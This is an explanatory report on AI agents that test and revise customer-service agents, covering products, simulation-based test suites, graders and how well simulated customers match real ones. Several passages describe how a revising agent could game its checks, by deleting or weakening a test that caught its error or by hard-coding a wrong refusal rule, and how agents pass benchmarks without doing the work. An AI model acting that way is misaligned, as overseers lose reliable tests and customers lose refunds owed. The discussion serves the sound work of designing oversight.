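# AI agents that test, review and revise customer-facing AI agents

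## What the second agent does and why it can be slower

Many companies now answer their customers with an AI agent, a program built on a large language model that converses by chat or telephone and can take actions such as cancelling a subscription or issuing a refund. These customer agents need constant upkeep because prices and policies change, customers ask for things nobody foresaw, and instructions that seemed clear when written turn out to have gaps. Support staff and consultants from the firms that sell the agents have done most of this work by hand. In 2026, several of those firms began to offer a second AI agent to do much of it. The second agent works for the staff of the company that uses the customer agent, and it runs offline, meaning outside live conversations. It writes test conversations, reads the records of real ones, looks for kinds of request that go badly, and drafts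 changes to the customer agent's instructions.

Upkeep grows with traffic. Fin, called Intercom until 2026, sells a customer agent that resolves more than two million customer issues a week for about 8,000 client companies, according to VentureBeat's *Intercom, now called Fin, launches an AI agent*. The director of product at Decagon, a competitor, estimates that the first build of an agent is 10% of the work and everything afterwards is 90% (Jiang, 2026, *Introducing Duet*). This is a seller's rule of thumb, not a measurement, but it shows where these companies expect demand.

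### The parts of a customer agent

The language model writes the replies and chooses each next step. By itself, it has no access to details such as when a particular subscription renewed or where a parcel is, so the company adds material of its own.

Some of that material is a knowledge base, usually a collection of help articles. *How to Build an AI Support Agent* (Tech With RJ, 2026) describes the common way to search it. Software converts the articles into vectors, which are lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. It then adds the few passages closest to the customer's question to the model's prompt. This method suits frequently asked questions, but it can't act on a customer's behalf, and Tech With RJ notes that it fails when a customer writes that their card was stolen.

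The agent acts through tools, which are operations it can call in other software. According to Microsoft, a Decagon agent's tools trigger actions in customer records, billing and order fulfilment. Because a tool that can pay out money can also pay it out wrongly, sellers restrict what agents can access. OpenAI (2026), in announcing its Presence platform for such agents, promises that each one receives only the knowledge and system access its job requires.

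A procedure is a set of written instructions, in ordinary language, for how the customer agent handles one kind of request. OpenAI calls it a standard operating procedure (SOP), and Decagon calls it an agent operating procedure (AOP). The model may not follow the procedure it is given. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview from about 2024, *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*, Bavor recalled an early prototype with a five-step process for returns. The prototype skipped to step five and called the returns function with a made-up user name and order number.

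Finally, there are rules for the handoff, when the customer agent passes a conversation to a person. By default, Fin's agent summarises the conversation and attaches the summary as an internal note for the employee who takes over, according to Intercom's *Escalate to a human*.

A bad answer can come from an outdated help article, a wrong condition in the procedure, an error returned by the billing system, or the model failing to follow a good instruction. The transcript often looks the same in all four cases, so finding the fault requires the trace, which is a record of the conversation together with the agent's tool calls, the sources it used and its intermediate steps.

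### Seconds against hours

Customers expect an answer to a typed question within seconds, and on the telephone even a short silence is awkward. This limits how much a customer agent can work out before it replies. *How to build a background observer for voice AI guardrails* (Parmelee, 2026), a guide from the voice-software company LiveKit, explains that if the model holding the conversation must also reason through safety rules in several steps, either the reasoning stays shallow or the reply comes late.

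The customer agent also sees only one conversation at a time. If it wrongly refuses a refund, nothing in that conversation shows that it refused forty other people in the same week for the same reason.

The second agent can be slower than the agent it checks because no customer is waiting for it. Decagon's version can work overnight and have its suggestions ready in the morning, according to *Introducing Duet Autopilot* (Jiang, 2026). The second agent can still be faster than a person. Brian Donohue, Fin's vice-president of product, told VentureBeat that the company's second agent, Operator, updates a client's help articles in about ten minutes, while a person would need hours and sometimes days.

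The second agent can use the extra time to run a stronger model. Operator runs on Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, while Fin's customer agent runs on Apex, a family of models that Fin built for answering customers. Donohue's reason for this was that Operator's work is closer to software engineering than to conversation. A different model is not required, however. In *Why we built Decagon Duet on Agent Operating Procedures*, Decagon's president, Sreenivas (2026), writes that the company first considered connecting a frontier reasoning model directly to its platform. It decided against this because it would have had to rebuild its existing workflow and tooling, and it built its second agent on the same kind of procedures that its customer agents follow.

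The extra time also lets a second agent compare hundreds of conversations before it draws a conclusion. It can draft a change, test it, throw it away and write another, whereas a customer agent cannot take back a sentence that a caller has already heard. Because the second agent reads conversations later, it can also check whether the customer gave up, asked for a person or came back the next day with the same problem.

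The drawback is that the second agent's help comes too late for the customer in question, and may come long afterwards. In *Autopilot in production* (Jiang, 2026), a manager at Perpay, a Decagon client, praises the second agent for finding a loop in the customer agent's behaviour that had been pushing conversations to human staff for months. This is evidence that the second agent's search is useful, but also that the fault had gone undetected for months.

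### The loop, followed through one invented case

A hypothetical company sells software by subscription. Its policy allows refunds on annual plans within 30 days of renewal and requires a person to handle refunds above $200. The customer agent has a refund procedure, a tool that looks up dates and payments, and a tool that issues refunds. The procedure mistakenly has the customer agent count the 30 days from the start of the plan, which in the billing system is the day the customer first signed up. The agent will therefore tell a customer who signed up three years ago, and whose $120 plan renewed ten days ago, that the refund period ended long ago.

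The second agent first turns the policy into test simulations, in which a language model plays the customer and the customer agent handles the request as though it were real. The simulated customers ask for refunds on different days, such as day 29 and day 31, and for different amounts, such as $120 and $480. A grader, which is a program or a language model, then decides whether each conversation met stated criteria. OpenAI's graders check whether the agent reached the right outcome, followed policy, used its tools correctly and escalated when it should have. Decagon's *The next generation of simulations* reports that the company runs its simulations on every version of an agent before release. In the invented company, all the tests pass because every test account is new, so its plan start date and latest renewal date are the same.

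Once real customers arrive, the second agent reads their conversations. Most refund requests go well, but those from long-standing customers end in complaints or demands to speak to a person far more often than the rest. These requests are a failing topic, meaning a group of similar conversations in which the customer agent does badly more often than it does elsewhere.

To find the cause, the second agent checks the traces. It sees that the lookup tool worked and the model followed the procedure exactly, so the fault must be in the procedure. Fin's users can diagnose faults in much the same way. Intercom's *How to use Fin Operator* walks through a conversation with incorrect refund instructions, which Operator traces to both an outdated article and a procedure step with an incorrect condition. Donohue gives a subtler example of a frequent cause, in which a client writes guidance that makes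 the agent repeat itself without giving it a way to stop.

The second agent now drafts a proposal to change a procedure or other setting, which a person sees as a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text. Here the proposal replaces "the start of the plan" with "the latest renewal". Both Fin and VentureBeat compare Operator's proposals to pull requests, which programmers use to review each other's code in the same line-by-line form.

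The second agent tests the draft before anyone sees it, and testing only the original complaint would not be enough. Suppose that in rewriting the step, the second agent also dropped the line about $200. The long-standing customer would get the $120, but the next customer would get $480 without any person having looked at the case. This is a regression, where something that worked before a change fails after it. Decagon's Autopilot runs each draft against the conversation that revealed the problem and a standing set of several hundred test conversations. In Jiang's example, an agent hands too many customers to people, and a fix could make it keep a sensitive complaint that a person ought to handle. If that happens, Autopilot revises the draft and tests it again.

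A person then approves, edits or rejects the proposal. If it passes, the company can release it to a fraction of its customers first. Decagon offers a randomised comparison in which some conversations run on the old behaviour and others on the new. The company making the change then widens the release if the results are good and rolls it back if they are not. After the release, Operator can suggest a monitor that checks later conversations for the same fault. Autopilot adds to its test set as new conversations come in, so the invented company's set may now include an account that is three years old.

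### Guardrails and human reviewers

Like the second agent, a run-time guardrail is an AI system that checks another AI system, but a guardrail acts during the conversation. One example is the background observer in Parmelee's guide, built for a ride-share company's support line. After each thing the caller says, the observer sends the caller's last ten turns to a separate model, which is slower and more capable than the one doing the talking. This happens in the background, so the caller never hears a pause. The separate model looks for five kinds of trouble, including physical danger, threats and attempted fraud. If it finds one, the observer adds an instruction to the customer agent's context, and the customer agent acts on it at its next turn.

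This arrangement shares some of the second agent's advantages, notably the stronger model. But it has access to only one call, and it reads only the caller's side, so it would not catch a customer agent misquoting the refund policy. Other guardrails do check the agent's own work. Sierra was already using "supervisor" agents for this in 2024, and Bavor justified them to Sequoia Capital by saying that language models are better at detecting errors in their output than at avoiding them. This was a founder's impression from practice, and he gave no figures.

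In the refund case, a guardrail and an offline agent would catch different errors. A guardrail on payments could stop the $480 refund before the money left, which no offline agent can do. But a guardrail that compared each reply with the written procedure would pass all the wrongful refusals, because each of them followed the procedure. A person or a system can detect that mistake only by comparing many refusals or checking the policy itself. Companies have reason to use both, and OpenAI's Presence includes both.

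Human quality review is closer to what the second agent does. Reviewers also read finished conversations and try to work out what went wrong. Intercom's *Meet Operator* describes the manual routine as reading the conversation, finding the cause in the configuration, fixing it and verifying the fix. It adds that most teams are short of capacity, so this work happens late or not at all. Reviewers can also read only a fraction of the conversations. At the invented company, a reviewer who reads fifty of several thousand refund conversations may never see one from a customer who has been with the company for three years.

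Jiang concedes that people have a different kind of advantage. Someone who maintains an agent knows the company's history and priorities, and a second agent has none of this knowledge until somebody writes it down. If the invented company had promised some customers 60 days in an email after a price rise, an employee in billing would recognise a refusal on day 45 as an error. A second agent with only the written policy would count the refusal as correct in every conversation it read. The two kinds of review can also inform each other, and Decagon's second agent takes in the findings of human reviewers.

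People can also act as a guardrail by stepping in during live chats. Jia (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, reports a randomised field experiment on Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. Some workers supervised an AI agent and took over its chats when necessary, while others handled all their chats without it. With the agent, the average chat was shorter and customers came back about as often, but they gave substantially lower ratings to the chats that the AI was eligible to handle. Takeovers preserved the quality of service when the problem was beyond the AI's ability. They worked less well when the customer was already frustrated, partly because workers then made less effort and sent fewer messages. Jia did not study offline agents, but if live takeovers work less well once a customer is angry, there is more to gain from fixing the fault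 before the next customer meets it.

### Four products

OpenAI's Presence platform, announced on July 22, 2026, supplies the customer agent along with its procedures, guardrails, simulations and graders. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, acts as the second agent. Through a plugin, it investigates production sessions, handoffs and other quality signals and suggests updates, which the client's team can test against the current version before approving a controlled release. OpenAI runs its own English-language telephone support on Presence and says this process quickly reduced handoffs there. Clients cannot set up Presence on their own. OpenAI's help pages say that the company's engineers or selected partners connect the systems, write in the policies and run the acceptance tests.

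Decagon introduced Duet in March 2026 as an assistant that staff talk to. On request, it writes procedures from customer transcripts, generates test scenarios and investigates live conversations. Duet Autopilot, which followed in June, repeats these steps by itself and stops for human approval. Since September, Autopilot has worked on two tracks. One starts as soon as an alert reports an error, and the other regularly audits the whole customer agent for less obvious faults, such as a handoff rule that nobody has checked since launch. Duet also runs on procedures, and Sreenivas explains that Decagon uses Duet to revise them. On October 22, Decagon announced an experimentation platform called Experiment Hub.

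Sierra divides the work between two agents. Explorer, which it announced in November 2025, scans every customer conversation in the background and sends a weekly briefing on what has changed and why. Staff can also ask it questions. Sierra says a health insurer used Explorer to find out what customers had asked during the previous year's enrolment season, then updated its agent's knowledge base before the next one opened. Ghostwriter, which followed in March 2026, builds and edits agents. It can carry out one of Explorer's recommendations at a click, and it tries changes in a sandbox, a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm, before preparing them for review, according to Sierra's *Agents as a Service*. The client can inspect what Ghostwriter built before it goes live, according to Sierra's *Ghostwriter*.

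Fin's Operator has been generally available since August 6, 2026. Fin describes its Fin agent as being for customers and Operator as being for the team. Much of Operator's work starts with a request. An employee pastes in a conversation that went wrong, or asks why fewer issues are being resolved, and Operator answers with an analysis and often a proposal. It can also run jobs on a schedule. Operator does more than review and revise another agent, since it also reports on human support staff and can tag, answer or close conversations in batches. It reads fewer conversations than Explorer, with a limit of 250 for a real-time analysis. Operator can set up a gradual release or a comparison between two versions and, with approval, publish the result. It cannot roll back a published release, so if the corrected refund procedure did harm, an employee would have to withdraw it by hand.

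## How an AI writes a test suite for another AI

The tests in the refund example all passed because none of the test accounts was old enough to expose the mistake. A test suite is the set of tests a company runs on each version of its agent. It can only catch mistakes that the tests give the agent a chance to make. Employees used to write these suites by hand. *DuetBench* (Lin, 2026) reports that Decagon's second agent created 81% of the test simulations on the company's platform in the week before June 9, 2026.

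### The parts of a simulation

A simulation has four parts, all fixed before the conversation starts: the customer's goal and the facts the customer knows, the starting state of the accounts and tools, the expected outcome, and the grading criteria. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes a prompt for generating almost the same list with a language model, plus the customer's manner, such as vague or frustrated.

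In one simulation for the refund procedure, the customer wants $120 back and doesn't remember when the plan renewed. The billing record shows that the plan renewed 29 days ago. The expected outcome is a refund of $120. The criteria are that the record shows exactly one refund of that amount and that the agent looked up the renewal date before promising anything.

These parts must be kept separate. *CARE*, by Jiang, Lei and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan (2026), describes a test system for a food-delivery support agent that gives each part to a different program. The simulated customer receives a goal, some initial knowledge and a set of reactions it can use only after certain events in the conversation. For example, it can deny having received a meal only after the agent has told it that the order was delivered. Another program keeps the order records and changes them only when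 someone carries out an action or a scheduled event falls due. If the agent writes that it has issued a refund but never calls the refund tool, the records don't change.

Only the grader is given the expected outcome, and only after the conversation has ended. If the simulated customer had it too, it might mention the right answer, and the agent would pass by agreeing. Withholding the outcome doesn't make the simulated customer behave like a real one.

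### Checking the records and judging the transcript

A grader can examine either the conversation or the company's records after it ends. To check the records, a program compares the final state of the database with a target state. τ-bench, a widely used academic benchmark of simulated customer service, mainly uses this method, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the removal of subjective judgment from the result as an advantage.

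This check can't distinguish a correct refusal from a failure to do anything, because both leave the same records. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that immediately ended every conversation passed 38% of the original τ-bench airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. At the invented company, the same agent would pass every test in which the right answer is to refuse a refund.

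A language model can judge what the records don't show, such as whether the agent gave the true reason for a refusal, but its verdicts are less stable. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran one benchmark 23 times with the same agent and the same 95 tasks, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this spread came from the agent, which did not act the same way every time, and some came from the grader, which wrote new criteria for every run. A company using such a grader could see its score rise by ten points after a change that had no effect. Writing the criteria into the test beforehand removes one source of this noise.

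Meituan's system checks each conversation in two ways. A case passes only if the agent took the required steps, did nothing the procedure forbids and left the records in the right state. Separately, a language model inspects the same transcripts for errors. An agent can do better than another on one check and worse on the other. A model that Meituan had trained on past conversations passed 93.0% of 559 cases, against 79.0% for the untrained model, but the inspection found a confirmed error in 6.42% of the trained model's conversations and 5.59% of the untrained model's.

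Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend giving the records priority. In their design, the language model grades only what can't be checked against the records, and it cannot overrule a failed check of the records. On 70 tasks with six models, this grader agreed with human experts in 401 of 420 cases. In the other 19, it failed a conversation that the experts would have passed. For refunds, a false failure is better than a false pass, since it takes up some of an employee's time, while a false pass can cost money. The tasks and the grader came from the same team, so agreement may be lower on other tasks.

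### Tests from the branches of a procedure

To generate tests from a written procedure, the testing agent can first turn the text into a graph with a node for each step and a branch for each condition. It then lists the paths from start to finish. For each path, it invents a customer with a reason to start the procedure and an account whose details should lead the customer-facing agent down that path. The expected outcome of the test is the one at the end of the path.

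An early version of this method came from the support-software company Zendesk. In *Automated test generation to evaluate tool-augmented LLMs as conversational AI agents* (Arcadinho, Aparício and Almeida, 2024), GPT-4 converts each procedure into a graph of the agent's steps, then into a graph of possible messages, and finally into sample conversations. Reviewers accepted 88% of these conversations, compared with 68% of those that GPT-4 wrote directly from the procedures. The 88% is somewhat inflated because people had already removed some bad graphs. When the researchers accounted for part of that filtering, the figure fell to 78%. Software can also count which paths in a graph have a test, which is hard to do with plain text.

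These tests had no simulated customer. Zendesk's software cut each conversation at every point where the agent had to act and compared the agent's next message or tool call with the expected one. Newer systems run the whole conversation. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) list every path through a graph and set the tools' answers in advance so that a compliant agent follows the chosen path. They then make up to two more tests from each path, one in which the customer cannot supply a required detail and one in which a tool fails. The result, JourneyBench, has 703 test conversations in online retail, lending and telecommunications.

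A language model also wrote JourneyBench's procedure graphs, producing ten in under an hour. The researchers estimate that people would have needed weeks. Five contact-centre workers then judged whether each graph was logical, coherent and suitably difficult, and only four of the ten satisfied all five reviewers on every point. A company's second agent has less to invent because it starts from an existing procedure. It can still misread a condition, and every test on the affected path will then contain the same error.

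Jiang and colleagues treat the decision as the unit to cover, meaning a point where one fact changes what the agent should do. For example, when a customer reports that a meal has not arrived, the procedure depends on whether the system lists the order as on its way or delivered. Two tests that differ only in this fact show whether the agent looks up the order or gives every such customer the same answer. The researchers also warn of false coverage, where the suite includes a test for a branch but the conversation never reaches it. If the agent answers without looking up the order, nobody mentions a delivery, so the customer never disputes it and that branch goes untested. Their system therefore counts a branch as covered only when a conversation reaches it.

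The prompt in *AgenticQwen* (2026) also has the model plan how the customer will push back. In its example, a traveller wants to cancel a flight, but the 24-hour limit has passed and there is no insurance. After the first refusal, the simulated customer insists that the booking time is wrong. The agent passes if the reservation is unchanged at the end.

Tests generated from a procedure miss business situations that its author never considered. Arcadinho and colleagues noticed that their graphs contained only well-behaved customers, so they inserted off-topic and hostile messages at random. These messages add difficult customers but no new business situations. If the refund procedure doesn't cover customers who paid twice, or whose employer paid, the graph has no fork for those cases and the second agent writes no test for them.

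A test written from a procedure also repeats the procedure's errors. The refund procedure counted 30 days from the start of the plan, so under a test based on that line, the correct response would be to refuse a customer of three years. The second agent in the earlier example avoided this error because it worked from the company's policy.

### Tests from past conversations

Recorded conversations show what real customers ask for, which a procedure does not. The second agent picks a conversation and extracts what the customer wanted and knew. It uses the trace to rebuild the account as it was at the start of the conversation, replacing real names and numbers with invented ones. It then sets the expected outcome and the criteria. If the conversation went badly, it also runs the current customer agent on the new test to confirm that the fault reappears.

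The hardest part of a test to write is the expected outcome, because a recording shows what the agent did, which may have been wrong. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) takes its customers' identities from an existing set of customer-service scenarios, but people wrote each case's deciding facts, tool responses and correct outcome by hand.

*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that removes the manual work. The software holds exploratory conversations with an agent and collects the rules that the agent states, such as that all flights in a reservation must be in the same cabin class. It writes one test for each rule and then varies the test, for example by leaving out a required detail. This works without access to the company's documents, but it assumes that the agent is usually right. At the invented company, the software would accept the agent's mistaken way of counting the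 30 days as correct and write a test that the faulty agent passes.

Such tests are better suited to detecting change. The researchers made eight copies of an airline agent and eight of a retail agent, and rewrote one policy rule in each copy. The tests caught all eight changes in the airline agent but only four in the retail agent. One of the four missed changes was to a rule about when to transfer a customer to a person, the same kind of rule as the invented company's $200 limit.

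Past conversations can't cover a new policy. If the invented company starts selling monthly plans with a seven-day refund period, it has no conversations about them on the first day. The records also contain few examples of rare cases, even expensive ones. Using both sources, as Decagon does, fills some of the gaps, but a case that appears in neither the procedure nor past conversations remains untested. An employee who remembers such a case, like the 60-day promise, can describe the test in a sentence.

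### Five tests for the refund procedure

The table shows five tests of the invented company's refund policy. Tests A to D use new accounts, where the plan's start date and latest renewal date are the same. In every test the customer wants a full refund.

| Test | What the customer knows | Starting state | Expected outcome | Grading criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has forgotten the renewal date | $120 plan, renewed 29 days ago | The agent refunds $120 | One refund of $120 in the records |
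| B | Believes the plan renewed last week | $120 plan, renewed 31 days ago | The agent refuses | No refund; the transcript gives the correct date and the 30-day limit |
| C | Knows the price and date | $200 plan, renewed 12 days ago | The agent refunds $200 itself | One refund of $200; no handoff |
| D | Knows the price and date | $201 plan, renewed 12 days ago | The agent hands the case to a person | A handoff; no refund by the agent |
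| E | Knows the plan renewed recently | $120 plan, first bought three years ago, renewed ten days ago | The agent refuses (wrong) | No refund in the records |

The policy sends refunds above $200 to a person, so the agent should pay exactly $200 itself. The suite needs both test C and test D to check this boundary, because an agent that handed every refund to a person would pass test D, and an agent that paid any amount would pass test C. Suites often have only one test of such a pair. Lin and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the boundaries in their agents' policies had tests on both sides. This was true in all four areas they studied, both for their own software and for an earlier tool.

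The table has no test for day 30, because "within 30 days" doesn't settle whether the thirtieth day counts. The second agent should ask the company instead of choosing an answer. Smaller ambiguities have led to mistakes in benchmarks. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) corrects expected answers that were off by one in tasks about the "last N days". It also corrects a task about postponing a meeting by two hours. The benchmark had been marking models wrong for refusing, even though the change would have broken the task's own rule that no meeting ends after 6 p.m.

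Test E is wrong because the plan renewed ten days ago and the customer is owed $120. Suppose the second agent built the test from a recorded conversation and copied its outcome, a refusal, as the expected result. As long as the procedure counts from the start of the plan, the customer agent refuses and test E passes. Once the second agent finds this fault and drafts a correction, the customer agent follows the corrected procedure and pays the $120, so test E fails.

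If the second agent may propose only changes that pass every test, it will discard the correction. Or it may keep revising until all five tests pass, for instance by adding a line that refuses refunds on accounts more than a year old. Tests A to D would still pass because their accounts are new, but the company's original error would now be an explicit rule.

Vaghasiya and colleagues found an error of this kind in τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. A traveller cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answers $708, but the benchmark's expected answer is $1,628, which includes flights the traveller is cancelling. Revising the agent until it passed would teach it to include cancelled flights in the total. Across 112 conversations from this benchmark, the official verdict differed from the experts' in 11. The benchmark failed eight good conversations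 and passed three bad ones, including one in which the agent transferred a customer to a person without processing the two returns the customer had asked for.

### How often generated tests are wrong

Generated tests need a good deal of correction. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle emotional customers, used software to verify its generated tasks, but a manual review of all 580 then found 101 that needed correcting. *J-tau* (2026) reports that τ-bench still contains unsolvable tasks after several years of public use and a revision.

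Lin and colleagues had a separate model audit their tests against the agent's instructions, tool code and knowledge base. Depending on the area, 62.7% to 83.3% of the tests were sound, meaning that the expected behaviour followed entirely from those documents. A failed test can therefore mean a faulty agent, a faulty test or a mistaken grader, and the second agent has to find out which before it changes anything. An expert confirmed a real fault in 12 of 15 cases where an unaltered agent had failed a sound test.

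Software can easily catch some defects in a test. *EDGEGEN* (2026) checks each test against the database for two common ones, made-up identifiers and tool steps that require missing records. A second model can review the test for other defects. In *SpecOps* (2026), one agent wrote a test about replying to an email with third-quarter projections, and another found that no such projections existed. Decagon's simulations also check that the test was set up correctly.

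Neither check would catch test E, because its account is possible and its records are complete. Only a comparison with the policy shows that the expected outcome is wrong.

Decagon has published figures on how well its second agent writes tests. DuetBench, the benchmark Lin describes, runs on simulated client companies with their own procedures, tools, guardrails and artificial traffic. It has four groups of tasks: diagnosing problems, building procedures, generating simulations, and passing the exam Decagon uses to certify its own staff. For human comparisons, Decagon used recently certified employees. A building task passes only if all its simulations pass, so one wrong simulation is enough to fail a correct procedure.

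The test-writing part covered 20 procedures and 520 runs. Of the generated simulations, 58% were accurate at the first attempt and 88% were accurate after the second agent criticised and revised its own tests. The agent also found real bugs in 70% of the scenarios.

Lin doesn't define "accurate", but writes that self-critique removed more than two-thirds of the "false results". That fits the fall in inaccurate simulations from 42% to 12%, so an accurate simulation is probably one that passed or failed when it should have. Lin doesn't say who judged this. If people did, the gain is good evidence that self-critique works, but if a language model did, part of the gain may only be growing agreement between two models that make similar mistakes. Even at 88% accuracy, a suite of 300 tests would give about 36 false results.

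Decagon reported higher figures in September. *DuetBench-2* (Lin, 2026) scores each simulation on whether it faithfully reproduces the intended scenario and whether it checks the right success criteria. By August 26, 96% of simulations passed. The 88% figure from June is based on a different measure, so the two figures don't show a trend. This post doesn't identify who judged the simulations either.

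In the post, Decagon reports that the grader's verdicts were 99.5% accurate when compared with human labels and real production outcomes. Decagon doesn't say how many conversations it compared or how many of them were bad. If only 1% were bad, a grader with this accuracy could have missed half of them. The share of bad conversations that the grader catches would be more informative. An accurate grader also doesn't fix a wrong test. In test E, it would correctly find that the agent had refused and would pass the conversation.

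### When the procedure changes

Suppose the invented company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. Test A, with a renewal 29 days ago, now expects a refund that the policy forbids. It is stale, meaning that a later change made a correct test wrong. Test B, with a renewal 31 days ago, still expects the correct result, a refusal, but it can't show whether an agent has received the new rule, because an agent following the old one would also refuse. The suite needs new tests for renewals 13 and 15 days ago.

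Meituan replaces the whole suite whenever a procedure changes, which leaves no stale tests. Software generates the new suite from the latest version and then freezes it, so that every candidate agent faces the same cases. But Jiang and colleagues point out that scores from suites built on different versions are not comparable. Treating the new text as the authority is also risky. If someone rewrites the refund procedure and accidentally drops the line about $200, the new suite will have no branch for large refunds and no test D, so it will not catch the omission.

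Decagon keeps its test suite, and when a change to the agent makes a test outdated, the platform detects this and automatically "updates or removes" the test. This saves tedious work that people tend to put off, but it is dangerous when the software that maintains the tests is part of the same system that drafts the changes.

If the second agent drops the $200 line while correcting the refund date, as in the earlier example, test D fails. The failure shows only that the procedure and the test disagree, not whether the draft has broken a rule or test D is out of date. A model that compares test D with the new draft will find no mention of $200 and could reasonably conclude that the test is obsolete. If it then deletes the test, the suite passes with the error still in the draft. Decagon's announcement doesn't explain how the platform distinguishes an outdated test from one that has caught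 a mistake, or whether a person approves each removal.

According to Seuk's *Simulations*, Lorikeet, which sells customer agents to regulated industries, has an agent called Coach that creates simulations, runs them, fixes the customer agent's workflow and runs them again. If an agent in such a loop can also edit the tests, it can pass every test by improving the workflow or by making the tests easier, and the final score doesn't show which it did.

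One protection is to store each test with the sentence of company policy it enforces. Test D would cite the rule about refunds above $200, and the second agent could propose rewriting the test only after the company had changed that rule, not just because the procedure had been redrafted. Freezing the tests before the second agent starts drafting also helps. A person should see any deleted or rewritten test beside the change to the procedure. A support manager needs no technical knowledge to object to deleting the test "a refund of $201 goes to a person". But the manager would probably overlook test B, which still passes after the refund period changes and so appears in neither the failures nor the proposed edits.

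## How closely simulated customers match real ones

Testing with simulated customers relies on the assumption that an agent that does well with them will also do well with real ones. This may not hold even when the expected outcomes are correct, as they are in tests A to D, because a real customer asking for a refund may write differently from the language model that played the customer in the test.

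A simulated customer can match a real one in different ways. It can follow its script, pursuing its assigned goal and revealing facts only when the script allows. It can behave like a person, with the short messages, mistakes and bad temper of real customers. A group of simulated customers can also rank agents in the same order that real customers would. A simulator may follow its script perfectly without sounding like a real customer, or sound natural but forget its goal. A company choosing between two versions of a procedure mainly needs the ranking to be right, but a company that wants to know how often its agent will fail after release needs simulated customers that behave like real ones.

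Most of the research uses *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, which has 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a goal and some personal details that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or reservations. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the correct final state and give the customer any required facts, such as a price. Researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person or another model without changing anything else.

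### Following the script

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) compared simulated customers only with their instructions, not with people. Seven models took turns playing the customer in 375 telecoms, airline, retail and banking tasks from τ-bench's successor, with GPT-5.5 always as the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task and graded the customer's side of the conversation against them. On average across the four areas, the best simulator met all its criteria in 86% of conversations and the worst in 60%. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64% to 80% depending on which model played the customer.

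The simulated customer broke its script in 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, usually by giving information too early. One opened a telecoms conversation with its name and phone number, despite an instruction to wait until the agent asked. These errors had little effect on the agent's success rate, so the score didn't reveal them. But they saved the agent about one tool call per successful conversation, so it passed without doing part of the work the test was meant to check.

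The grader also missed some cases where the simulated customer didn't follow its script. In the telecoms tasks, software could check whether the simulated customer had really changed the settings on its phone. The customer had skipped a required step in 54 of 658 conversations, and the grader still passed 23 of those on every criterion.

### Behaving like a person

In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), raters with experience in service work gave 200 simulated complaint conversations an average of 4.12 out of 5 for realism. Such ratings can't show whether an agent would do as well with people as it does with simulated customers. Researchers have to test the agent with people to find that out.

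*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, always with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the 18 tasks, the researchers had run tasks five times each with simulated customers and picked three at every success rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 points. The agent's overall success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%, while its success rate with Americans was 45.2%.

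This small difference is the net result of larger ones in opposite directions. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with Americans only 39.0% of the time. Chance explains part of the first gap, because five runs are too few to show that an agent never succeeds. Even so, a second agent that relied on these tests would work hardest on tasks whose difficulty they exaggerated and neglect others that are harder with real customers than with simulated ones.

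The simulated results were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian participants. The average gap in the table is the absolute difference between the success rates with people and with simulated customers at each difficulty level, averaged across levels.

| Participants | Agent's success with people | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
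| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

The difference in success between the two American dialects remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, so its figures are less certain. But a company that tested only with simulated customers would not have seen that its agent served this group so much worse.

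Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found a clearer bias in the agent's favour. They ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent and either one of 451 people or one of 31 models as the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

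People were harder to serve partly because they wrote less. They used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They also used polite words such as "please" less often, in 15% of messages compared with 49% for GPT-4o. When something went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, while simulated customers tended to suggest another approach. More capable models don't necessarily simulate customers better. On the researchers' index of resemblance to people, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. People compared with one another scored 92.7.

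The participants in both studies were playing a role, so they are imperfect stand-ins for real customers too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human participants and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with humans and 40% of those with simulated customers. Some of the human participants had probably misread their instructions. Real customers have no instructions to misread, though they can still get a date wrong or ignore a question.

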